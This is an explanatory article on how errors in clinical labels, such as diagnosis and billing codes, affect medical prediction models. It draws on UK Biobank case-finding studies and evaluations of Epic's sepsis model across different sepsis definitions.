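Menon and colleagues also show that a model can still rank patients correctly despite some label errors that depend on the patient. This holds, for example, when labels are wrong most often for patients whose chance of illness is near 50% and less often for clearer cases on either side. They tested this with images of handwritten sixes and sevens. When they changed 16% of the training labels, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart, a simple linear model still classified 98.7% of new images correctly. With 39% changed,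 it classified 82.6% correctly.

### Cheap labels that trained good models

Random label errors weaken the signal, but a larger dataset can compensate. In the invented cohort, a 10-point difference in true risk appears as a 5.9-point difference in the chance of a code. By a rough calculation, a model would need about twice as many coded patients as perfectly labelled ones to estimate such a difference equally well. The codes for 10,000 patients would then be as useful as about 5,000 chart reviews, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at 20 minutes each. *ACE* (2021), which describes a search engine for patient records, reports that models trained on large sets of automatically generated labels often outperform models trained on smaller expert-labelled sets.

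Humbert-Droz, Mukherjee and Gevaert, in *Strategies to Address the Lack of Labeled Data for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), trained models to recognise symptoms such as cough and chest pain in doctors' notes. They labelled more than 500,000 Stanford notes with the symptom codes from the same visits, which they expected to be incomplete. They made a second set of labels with rules that searched the notes for each symptom and checked the ten words on either side for signs that the doctor had ruled it out, or that it was a past symptom or a relative's. Training on the rule-based labels instead of the codes improved sensitivity by 10% on average. The models also performed well on 1,008 discharge summaries that four people had annotated by hand, so the result does not depend on testing the models against the kind of labels they were trained on.

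This agrees with the Stanford diabetes study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which a model trained on keyword labels was more accurate than the keywords. But the same proxy label can work well in one health system and badly in another. In *Identifying anaphylaxis using weakly-supervised prediction models and natural language processing*, Williamson, Cronkite and colleagues (2026) trained models on four proxy labels for anaphylaxis and tested them against chart reviews at Kaiser Permanente Washington and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One label counted how often the notes mentioned anaphylaxis or epinephrine, the drug used to treat it. The Kaiser model trained on that label had an AUROC of 0.931 on Kaiser's reviewed charts, compared with 0.684 for the model trained on diagnosis codes.

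On Vanderbilt's charts, models trained on the text-based labels had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, little better than guessing, and the code-based models had AUROCs of about 0.66. Williamson and colleagues suggest that the reason is the kind of text available, since Kaiser had only outpatient notes and messages while Vanderbilt also had hospital and emergency notes. Kaiser's reviewers were also limited to those outpatient records when they decided who had had anaphylaxis, so the label and the reference standard came from the same text, which may have raised the AUROC at Kaiser.

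### Errors that depend on the patient

The invented cohort could consist of two groups of 5,000, each with 500 ill patients, so that the true risk is 10% in both. Specificity is 99% in both groups, but sensitivity is 70% in group A and 50% in group B, perhaps because doctors test group B less often. The cohort still has 600 correct codes and 90 false ones, so a chart review of the whole cohort would find a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, as before.

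| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of illness | 10% | 10% |
| Ill patients with the code | 350 | 250 |
| Well patients with the code | 45 | 45 |
| Risk predicted by a perfect model of the code | 7.9% | 5.9% |

The model ranks patients correctly within each group but not between groups. A score of 7.9% corresponds to a true risk of 10% in group A but 14.1% in group B. If a clinic followed up everyone with a score of at least 7.9%, it would follow up a group A patient with a true risk of 12% but not a group B patient with the same risk.

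Testing the model against the code cannot reveal the problem, however large the test set, because new patients from the same hospital have codes with the same errors. The model predicts that 7.9% of group A and 5.9% of group B will have the code, which matches the recorded rates. A fairness audit that compared predicted with recorded rates in each group would therefore find no error. A model that predicted the true rate of 10% for both groups would fail the same audit, because it would seem to overestimate risk by 2.1 percentage points in group A and 4.1 in group B.

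Removing group membership from the model's inputs does not necessarily help, because other features, such as postcode or clinic, can reveal it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven datasets that included chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They changed some of one group's positive training labels to negative, which lowers the label's sensitivity for that group, and left the test labels unchanged. They also varied how well the other features identified the group, and in separate experiments removed some or all of its members from the training data. Biased labels combined with features that identified the group did far more harm than having few members of the group in the training data. The label errors were artificial, and the researchers treated the original labels as correct.

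### Testing models against blood samples in UK Biobank

To measure the damage from real label errors, researchers need to know the true condition of people whom doctors never tested. Jeong and colleagues could use UK Biobank's enrolment blood tests, which showed that records missed 19% of people with results in the diabetes range, 32% in the kidney disease range and 62% in the anaemia range.

These errors depended strongly on the patients' features. Jeong and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in the diabetes range already had a diabetes diagnosis on record, using features such as age and recent contact with doctors. Among the tenth with the lowest predictions, 20% had a diagnosis on record, compared with 98% among the tenth with the highest. These percentages are the label's sensitivity in the formula, which therefore varied with *x*. Diagnosis itself causes part of this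 pattern, since people who know they have diabetes see doctors and have blood tests more often.

The researchers then set the models a practical task called case finding, which means choosing people without a diagnosis for a blood test. Each model used the same information from before enrolment: personal details, use of health care, and the diagnosis and other codes of the previous year. The blood results were never inputs. The models differed in the label used to train them:

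- The recorded label marked anyone with an earlier diagnosis or relevant prescription.
- The measured label marked people whose enrolment blood test was in the disease range, and the models trained on it used only people without a record.
- The combined label marked anyone who had either a record or a blood result in the disease range.
- The later-diagnosis label marked people without a record who gained one within a set period, such as five years.

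All the models used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They then scored people who had not been in their training data and had no record of the condition. The table shows how many cases per 1,000 blood tests would have been found with each label if the 10% of people with the highest scores had been tested.

| Condition | Random choice | Recorded label | Combined label | Diagnosis within five years | Measured label |
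|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes range | 7.5 | 15.2 | 18.9 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Kidney disease range | 3.7 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 17.1 |
| Anaemia range | 30 | 64.7 | 76.3 | 67.7 | 91.6 |

Models trained on the recorded label did much better than choosing people at random, but they found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than models trained on the measured label. The gap was wider for people with more abnormal results. For haemoglobin below 11 grams per decilitre, models trained on the recorded label found 48% fewer cases, so borderline values that a doctor might reasonably ignore do not explain the gap.

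Wrong labels explain only part of the gap, because the models also trained on different people. The recorded-label model trained on everyone, including people whose diabetes doctors were already treating, while the measured-label model trained only on people without a record of diabetes. The combined-label model is a fairer comparison because it also trained on everyone. The recorded-label model found 8% to 20% fewer cases than the combined-label model.

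The result also depends partly on the type of model. Logistic regression models trained on the recorded and measured labels found equally many cases of kidney disease, apparently because the measured label provided only about 500 positive examples for a model with 627 features. When the researchers removed the 512 features that counted individual codes, the model trained on the recorded label found 17% fewer cases than the one trained on the measured label. A measured label can therefore lose its advantage if it provides too few positive examples.

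### Which patients the models missed

The recorded-label model found 32% of the undiagnosed diabetes cases among non-white participants, and the measured-label model found 89%. Both models found 18% of the undiagnosed cases among white participants.

The measured-label model achieved this by selecting 74% of non-white participants with no recorded diabetes for a blood test, compared with 26% for the recorded-label model. Under either model, about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range. The group contained only 157 undiagnosed cases. The measured-label model found about 90 more of them than the recorded-label model, which took roughly 2,900 extra tests. Some of the gain may not be real, because glycated haemoglobin can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. The measured label is a proxy too, and its errors may also differ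 between groups.

The records had missed only slightly more cases among non-white participants, 22% compared with 18%. That difference seems too small to explain such a large gap in the model's choices. More likely, the model trained on recorded labels learned to rely on signs of treatment, such as prescriptions and frequent appointments, which people with undiagnosed diabetes do not have.

Among participants in the anaemia range, 57% of non-white people had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white people. The figures were 45% in the most deprived areas and 34% in the least deprived. Records therefore do not always miss more illness in disadvantaged groups. The measured label brought the largest gains for people under 55, where the share of cases found rose from 25% to 43%, and for men, where it rose from 12% to 23%. For kidney disease, the measured label increased the number of cases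 found among people aged 65 and over but reduced it among those under 55, although the younger group had only 48 cases.

### Later diagnoses as a label and as a test

Researchers train many health-record models to predict later diagnoses and test them on the same outcome. In UK Biobank, a diabetes model trained on diagnoses from the next five years found as many cases as one trained on blood tests. Doctors record diabetes sooner than kidney disease or anaemia. They recorded most of the previously unrecorded diabetes cases within five years, compared with 55% for kidney disease and under a third for anaemia.

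Using later diagnoses to test models could lead researchers to choose the wrong one. Jeong and colleagues compared two models by their AUROC, first against the enrolment blood test and then against diagnoses in the following five years:

| Condition | Outcome used for the test | Trained on blood tests | Trained on later diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Blood test | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| Diabetes | Later diagnosis | 0.692 | 0.720 |
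| Kidney disease | Blood test | 0.818 | 0.796 |
| Kidney disease | Later diagnosis | 0.727 | 0.760 |
| Anaemia | Blood test | 0.710 | 0.628 |
| Anaemia | Later diagnosis | 0.634 | 0.696 |

For anaemia, the model trained on later diagnoses was the worst of the four gradient-boosting models at identifying who was anaemic, but a team with only medical records would have chosen it because it was the best at predicting who would be diagnosed.

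A later diagnosis may also be an old illness that a doctor has only just recorded. Of the people who first had diabetes recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% already had a blood result in the diabetes range at enrolment, and another 26% had one just below it. A model that seems to predict new diabetes in such data is partly detecting diabetes that patients already have.

One limit of the study is that some abnormal results do not last. When UK Biobank retested some participants a few years later, 26% of those with an anaemic result at enrolment and still no record of anaemia were anaemic again. In the equivalent diabetes group, which had only 23 people, 43% again had a diabetic result. The participants are also healthier and less deprived than the British population, and the researchers tested the models only within UK Biobank. The study cannot show whether finding these cases earlier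 would have improved anyone's health.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled patients

One response to missing codes is to stop treating patients without a code as well. In positive-unlabelled learning, a patient with the code counts as ill and a patient without it counts as unknown. The method assumes that no well patient has the code, which means a specificity of 100%. The formula then becomes

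P(label = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(ill | *x*)

where *c* is the share of ill patients who have the code, or its sensitivity. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that a model trained in the ordinary way estimates the left side, the chance of having the label. Dividing its output by *c* gives the chance of illness.

This works if *c* is the same for every ill patient, which Elkan and Noto (2008) called the "selected completely at random" assumption. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) states that the assumption requires an ill patient's chance of being labelled not to depend on their features. The labelled patients are then a random sample of all the ill ones.

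Even if *c* is constant, the records alone may not determine its value. If 6% of patients with certain features have the code, then *c* could be 0.6 with 10% of them ill, or 0.3 with 20% ill. Researchers can estimate *c* from patients whose features make the illness practically certain. If 60% of those patients have the code, then *c* is about 0.6.

False positives also inflate the estimated prevalence, especially for rare illnesses. Dividing the invented cohort's coded share of 6.9% by 0.6 gives a prevalence of 11.5%, though the true figure is 10%. If only 1% of patients were ill, the same method would give 2.7%, because most of the coded patients would be well.

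The bigger weakness is the assumption that *c* does not vary. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most data of this kind violate it, for example because more obvious cases are more likely to be labelled. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, propose the weaker assumption that *c* can depend on some of the patient's features, and a method that estimates the risk of illness and the chance of a label together. But researchers must decide in advance which features can affect *c*, because they cannot tell from the records whether a group is rarely ill or is often ill and rarely diagnosed.

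UK Biobank allowed an unusually good test because its blood samples let Jeong and colleagues estimate *c* for people with different features. For all three conditions, *c* varied predictably with those features, so the "completely at random" assumption failed. The researchers then used the estimates to correct a model trained on the recorded label.

Dividing by *c* would not have been enough, because case finding concerns only people without a record. If *g* is the predicted chance of having a record, the chance that a person without one is ill is

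*g* × (1 − *c*) ÷ [*c* × (1 − *g*)]

Suppose two people each have a 10% chance of having a disease. Doctors record it in 90% of cases among people like the first person and 50% among people like the second, and never record it in healthy people. The two people's chances of having a record are therefore 9% and 5%, so a model trained on records ranks the first person higher. But if neither has a record, the first person has a 1.1% chance of being ill and the second a 5.3% chance, so the second should have the blood test first.

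The table shows the number of cases found per 1,000 tests with and without the correction, using the 115 features that remained after the researchers removed the counts of individual codes:

| Condition and model | Recorded label | Recorded label, corrected | Measured label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 15.6 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Diabetes, boosting | 15.7 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Kidney disease, logistic regression | 14.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
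| Kidney disease, boosting | 14.3 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Anaemia, logistic regression | 56.8 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Anaemia, boosting | 67.1 | 80.7 | 89.7 |

The correction helped in every case except diabetes with boosting, where the small gain could be due to chance. Simply dividing by *c* helped much less, and for anaemia with boosting it raised the number found only from 67.1 to 70.3.

The correction needed blood results to estimate *c*, but a team with those results can train on them directly. Direct training found more cases of diabetes with both types of model, and of anaemia with boosting. The correction might have been more useful when blood results were scarce, so the researchers repeated the comparison using logistic regression and blood results for a random 10% of the training participants. Direct training was still better for anaemia, and there was no clear difference for the other two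 conditions. These results make the correction hard to recommend for illnesses that doctors record selectively, unless researchers have good outside evidence about which cases go unrecorded.

### Why more features can make a model worse

When a label is biased, adding a feature can make a model worse at predicting the true condition, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. This can happen even though an extra feature always helps an ideal model predict the label. Developers usually give a model every feature they have, expecting useful ones to improve it and useless ones to do no harm.

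In the invented cohort, the true risk of illness is 10% in both groups. A model given only the patient's group predicts 7.9% for group A and 5.9% for group B, which is 2.1 and 4.1 points too low. A model given no information about the patient predicts 6.9% for everyone, which is 3.1 points too low. Adding the group improves predictions of the code but raises the average squared error against the true risk from 9.6 to 10.6.

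The paper's theorem compares a model that uses the features *X* with one that also uses an extra feature *Z*, both trained on the proxy label. Among patients with the same *X*:

error with *Z* − error without *Z* = variation that *Z* adds to the predictions − 2 × covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome

Both errors are average squared errors against the true outcome. The added variation is never negative, so *Z* improves the model only if it moves the predictions towards the truth enough to outweigh that variation. In the example, the added variation is 1.0 and the covariance is zero, so adding *Z* raises the error from 9.6 to 10.6. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice is right and extra features help.

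Developers should therefore leave out a feature that would enter the model as a linear term if, among otherwise similar patients, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true condition in the other, or if it is unrelated to the true condition. Suppose the true risk in group B were 12% instead of 10%. Its chance of the code would be 6.9%, still below group A's 7.9%, so a model that included group as a feature would give the sicker group lower scores. If the true risk in group B were 15%, its chance of the code would be 8.4%, and including group would help. Predictions would still be too low in both cases, because the choice of features does not correct the label.

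The paper's main example comes from criminal justice. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, because heavy policing produces more arrests for the same behaviour. A model trained to predict arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, therefore gives a higher risk score to the person who is less likely to offend. Similarly, if two patients have the same number of diagnosis codes but one sees doctors far more often, that patient will probably gain more codes but may be the healthier of the two.

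Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on data about a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs. They trained two models to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other left those out and used only 128 features describing current health. The researchers then counted how many of the highest-scoring patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size tested, and it also selected more Black patients. The data were synthetic, generated to resemble real patients' records, so the size of the gain may differ in practice.

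Developers can calculate how a feature relates to the label, but they can calculate how it relates to the true condition only if they have measured that condition in at least some patients. One recommendation is to collect these measurements for a small group, even one too small to train a model, and use them to choose the features. Without these measurements, the choice depends on assumptions about how the label arose.

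In UK Biobank data, the effect of removing features that describe people's use of health care varied between illnesses. Jeong and colleagues removed 48 such features, including recent appointments and prescriptions. For diabetes, this increased the cases found by the logistic regression model trained on the recorded label from 15.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 tests, but reduced those found by the model trained on blood tests from 20.5 to 18.8. The features contained useful information about who had diabetes, but training on the recorded label had taught the model to use it badly. The diabetes differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them. For anaemia, removing the same features reduced the cases found by the recorded-label model from 56.8 to 48.8 per 1,000 tests.

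## When the label depends on billing and treatment: sepsis prediction

No single test establishes sepsis, an organ-damaging reaction to infection, so researchers can't check a sepsis label against a blood test as they could a diabetes label in UK Biobank. Doctors have to judge whether the patient has an infection, whether an organ is failing, and whether the infection caused the organ failure, and they can be uncertain about each. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023) found laboratory proof of infection in only 56% of patients with severe sepsis at ten German hospitals.

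### Four definitions

Without a test, hospitals and researchers rely on rules, and different rules serve different purposes.

| Definition | Main use | Who counts as a case |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | Hospital payment | A patient to whom a coder assigns a sepsis code |
| Sepsis-3 (2016) | Research and model building | A patient with a culture order, antibiotics and a rise in an organ failure score |
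| Adult Sepsis Event | National surveillance by the CDC, the US public health agency | A patient with a culture, sustained antibiotics and organ failure at about the same time |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting to Medicare | A patient with a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast pulse) and organ failure within six hours |

The Sepsis-3 row describes the version that researchers calculate from health records. Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it in two steps in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). A patient counted as having a suspected infection if a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received the first of at least two antibiotic doses between 72 hours before that order and 24 hours after it. The patient counted as having sepsis if their organ failure score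 also rose by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

A patient therefore cannot meet this definition unless a clinician suspects an infection and treats it. Suppose the illness in the invented cohort is sepsis, and doctors treat only the 720 of the 1,000 ill patients whose illness they recognise. The label can mark at most those 720. If a model flagged the other 280, those alerts would count as false alarms, although those patients would benefit most from them.

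The CDC's definition depends on treatment in another way, because a patient's circulation or lungs count as failing only if doctors intervene, for example with a ventilator. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* points out that this makes the definition more likely to count patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment and can get into intensive care. A frail patient who has declined intensive care could be just as ill and not be counted. The paper gives the definition a sensitivity of 70%, specificity of 98% and PPV of 70%.

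### What chart review found about the codes

Trained physicians read 10,334 charts from 2015 to 2017 for a study by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, who oversampled likely sepsis cases and then weighted the results to represent all admissions. The physicians could not see the billing data, although some charts contained diagnosis codes. Severe sepsis meant sepsis with organ failure under the older definition that German codes then followed. The billing code for it had a sensitivity of 34.4% and a PPV of 83.3%.

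| Severe sepsis | According to billing codes | According to chart review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of admissions | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| Share of these patients who died in hospital | 41.9% | 27.8% |

The count is low because the sensitivity is low. Coders correctly marked 34.4% of the 3.3%, or 1.1% of admissions, and false positives raised the total to 1.4%.

The death rate among coded patients was too high because coders missed milder cases more often. The codes' sensitivity was 39% among patients who had been in intensive care and 25% among the rest. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 ill patients in the invented cohort die, and the code marks 120 of them and 480 of the 850 survivors. The death rate among these 600 patients is 20%, but the true rate is 15%. If coders began to mark every case, the rate would appear to fall by a quarter without any change in care. Death rates appeared to fall in much the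 same way when Boston hospitals began coding milder organ failure.

Many of the codes were missing because no one had written down the diagnosis. Only half of the records of patients with severe sepsis contained the word "sepsis". The code was given to 7.6% of patients when the word was absent and 61.8% when it was present. Schwarzkopf and colleagues think coders did not code many of the documented cases because a sepsis diagnosis often adds nothing to a German hospital's payment.

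German coding rules also contributed. *Comparing the validity of different ICD coding abstraction strategies* (Fleischmann-Struzek, Thomas-Rüddel and colleagues, 2018) reports that coders could not record sepsis without a blood culture. If the culture was negative, the patient had to show all four standard signs of inflammation. Doctors take cultures in only about two-thirds of cases, and about half of those come back positive. By these figures, about a third of patients could not receive the code, and another third could receive it only if they had all four signs.

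A broader rule, which counts anyone with both an infection code and an organ failure code, raised sensitivity to 72.7% in the ten hospitals but lowered the PPV to 35.0%. It would label nearly 7% of admissions as severe sepsis, about twice the true rate.

Sensitivity also ranged from 10.7% at one hospital to 58.5% at another, so the codes are nearly useless for comparing hospitals. Schwarzkopf and colleagues calculated each hospital's death rate from sepsis, adjusted for how ill its patients were, once from codes and once from charts. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.09. When they took the sepsis cases from the charts and only the patients' other illnesses from the codes, the correlation was 0.91, so most of the disagreement came from the sepsis codes. A model trained on pooled codes from these hospitals could learn that sepsis is rare at hospitals where doctors seldom record the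 diagnosis.

Definitions that use clinical data can identify sepsis better than administrative codes. A team led by Chanu Rhee of the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute applied a US definition of sepsis for children to 3.9 million hospital stays (HealthDay, 2026). Reviewers compared it with the medical records of 581 high-risk stays at three hospitals and found a sensitivity of 69.9% and a specificity of 93.1%. Administrative codes were less sensitive and about equally specific.

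The specificity applies only to high-risk children like those in the review. The definition marked 1.3% of all 3.9 million stays as sepsis, so its specificity among all hospitalised children would be about 98.7% even if all of those labels were wrong. Its sensitivity among all hospitalised children could be lower than 69.9%, since the reviewers did not look for missed cases among children at low risk.

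### A model trained on billing codes

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 as part of its record software. The model is a logistic regression that gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100, updated throughout the stay. It alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals had it.

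According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if their hospital had billed for it, and set the time of onset at when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would begin treating patients whose bills would later include sepsis. If American coders missed the same share of cases as German ones, about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis would have entered the training data as non-cases.

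In 2021, researchers at Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis under a definition close to those of Medicare and the CDC. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model sent alerts for 18% of patients, found 33% of those with sepsis, and had a PPV of 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

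Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the label. Billing practices differ between hospitals and between services within a hospital, and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis, so a model trained on their actions learns to miss them too. Singh said the researchers and Epic defined sepsis and its onset differently, and he did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals should tune the threshold before using the model. This is a fair point about the false alarms, but it does not explain the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same group as a weakness, since it was only 7% of the patients with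 sepsis. The model raised alerts for 18% of stays, or about 6,900, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients for each of the 183.

Later tests at other hospitals had results similar to Michigan's. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the original model across 922,754 patients. Results varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

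Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that one study, which used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis, did find an AUROC of 0.83. The comparison is loose because the hospitals differed as well as the labels, but a model trained on billing codes would be expected to do best when tested against codes.

### How clinicians' actions leak into predictions

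A model can also look accurate because its inputs contain signs that a clinician has already recognised the illness. Researchers call this label leakage. Suppose a model for the invented cohort has one input, whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. By the time the 1,000 ill patients meet the definition of sepsis, doctors have ordered antibiotics for 700 of them and for 900 of the 9,000 well patients. The model's AUROC is then 0.80, but it flags only patients whom doctors are already treating. Before doctors order any antibiotics, the input is "no" for everyone and the AUROC is 0.5.

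Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this affected the first version of Epic's model, which uses antibiotics as an input. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which (4.9%) involved sepsis under the CDC's criteria or Medicare's. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier in two steps. The earliest cut-off was the time of the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge the severity of suspected sepsis.

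| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from after patients developed sepsis, so it is a poor measure of how well the model predicts sepsis. At the earliest cut-off, the PPV was about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random.

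The two cut-offs differ so much because clinicians usually act before a patient meets the criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, they placed at least one of the four orders before that point. The earliest order was a lactate test in 47% of cases, antibiotics in 24% and blood cultures in 20%.

Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the time of the first treatment order and 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model gained from clinicians'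 orders.

Version 1's label probably encouraged this reliance. It placed onset at the time a clinician intervened, so a test ordered an hour earlier because the patient looked unwell would be a strong predictor, and the model would learn to give it weight.

### A new version with a clinical label

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Its training labels come from the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. It also uses boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

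Wong and colleagues tested version 2 in 227,091 hospital and emergency department encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
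| AUROC before the first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 1, running on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better at every site. Its accuracy fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so leakage through these orders appears to be much smaller than in version 1.

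The 60% sensitivity is less impressive given the last row of the table. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. If those patients count as missed, the sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, and it falls to about 54% at Emory.

The label still depends on treatment. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics. Their hospitals were also using the alerts, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as a case. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. They found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect unlikely. But the hospitals had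 already been using version 1's alerts, so the earlier rates may have included some such cases.

Most alerts were false at every site, and the model does worse when each score is judged separately than when each patient is. It produces a new score every 15 minutes, and researchers usually judge it by each patient's highest one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at three Boston-area hospitals, using version 2 without local retraining. Using each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked, hour by hour, whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

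Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed a later true one. Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had retrained the model, found that the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.86, when they evaluated individual scores as predictions of sepsis in the next four hours.

### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition affects the results by scoring one model against three definitions in the same patients. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 past encounters from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, using Sepsis-3 labels, then ran it on 198,494 new encounters between March and August 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the alerts could not influence the labels.

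| | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 3,881 (2.0%) | 2,366 (1.2%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 4.5 hours |

The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the average PPV across all thresholds. A model that guessed would score about the share of patients with sepsis, so the AUPRC tends to be higher when cases are more common. Allowing for this, the model did best on SEP-1, which was not the definition it had trained on. Its AUPRC was about 13 times what guessing would achieve on SEP-1, compared with about eight times on Sepsis-3 and nearly six times on the Adult Sepsis Event. A likely reason is that the researchers' version of SEP-1 uses signs such as pulse and temperature, which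 are also among the model's inputs, and does not require a culture or antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3, which is true of the AUPRC and the PPV when they are not adjusted for how common the cases are.

The definitions also differed in how many patients they labeled among those who were not admitted. Of the 135,163 emergency department encounters that ended without admission, 374 counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, 44 under SEP-1 and six under the Adult Sepsis Event. The Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotics, which a hospital can hardly record for someone who has gone home. These encounters also raised the AUROC, because they were two-thirds of the total and very few were labeled as sepsis. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, whose risk is harder to tell apart.

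Dutta and colleagues also checked for leakage by keeping only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC did not fall for Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event. This is limited evidence against leakage, because both definitions can set the onset of sepsis at the culture or the antibiotics, so the main analysis had already excluded most of the later scores. The AUROC fell slightly for SEP-1, whose onset time does not depend on those orders.

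For Sepsis-3, the lactate test is a better check, because that definition's timing starts with a culture or antibiotics, not a lactate test. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis used only scores from before the first lactate order. Some of that drop may come from a change in the patients included, since the AUPRC rose to 0.38, as it would in a group with a higher rate of sepsis.

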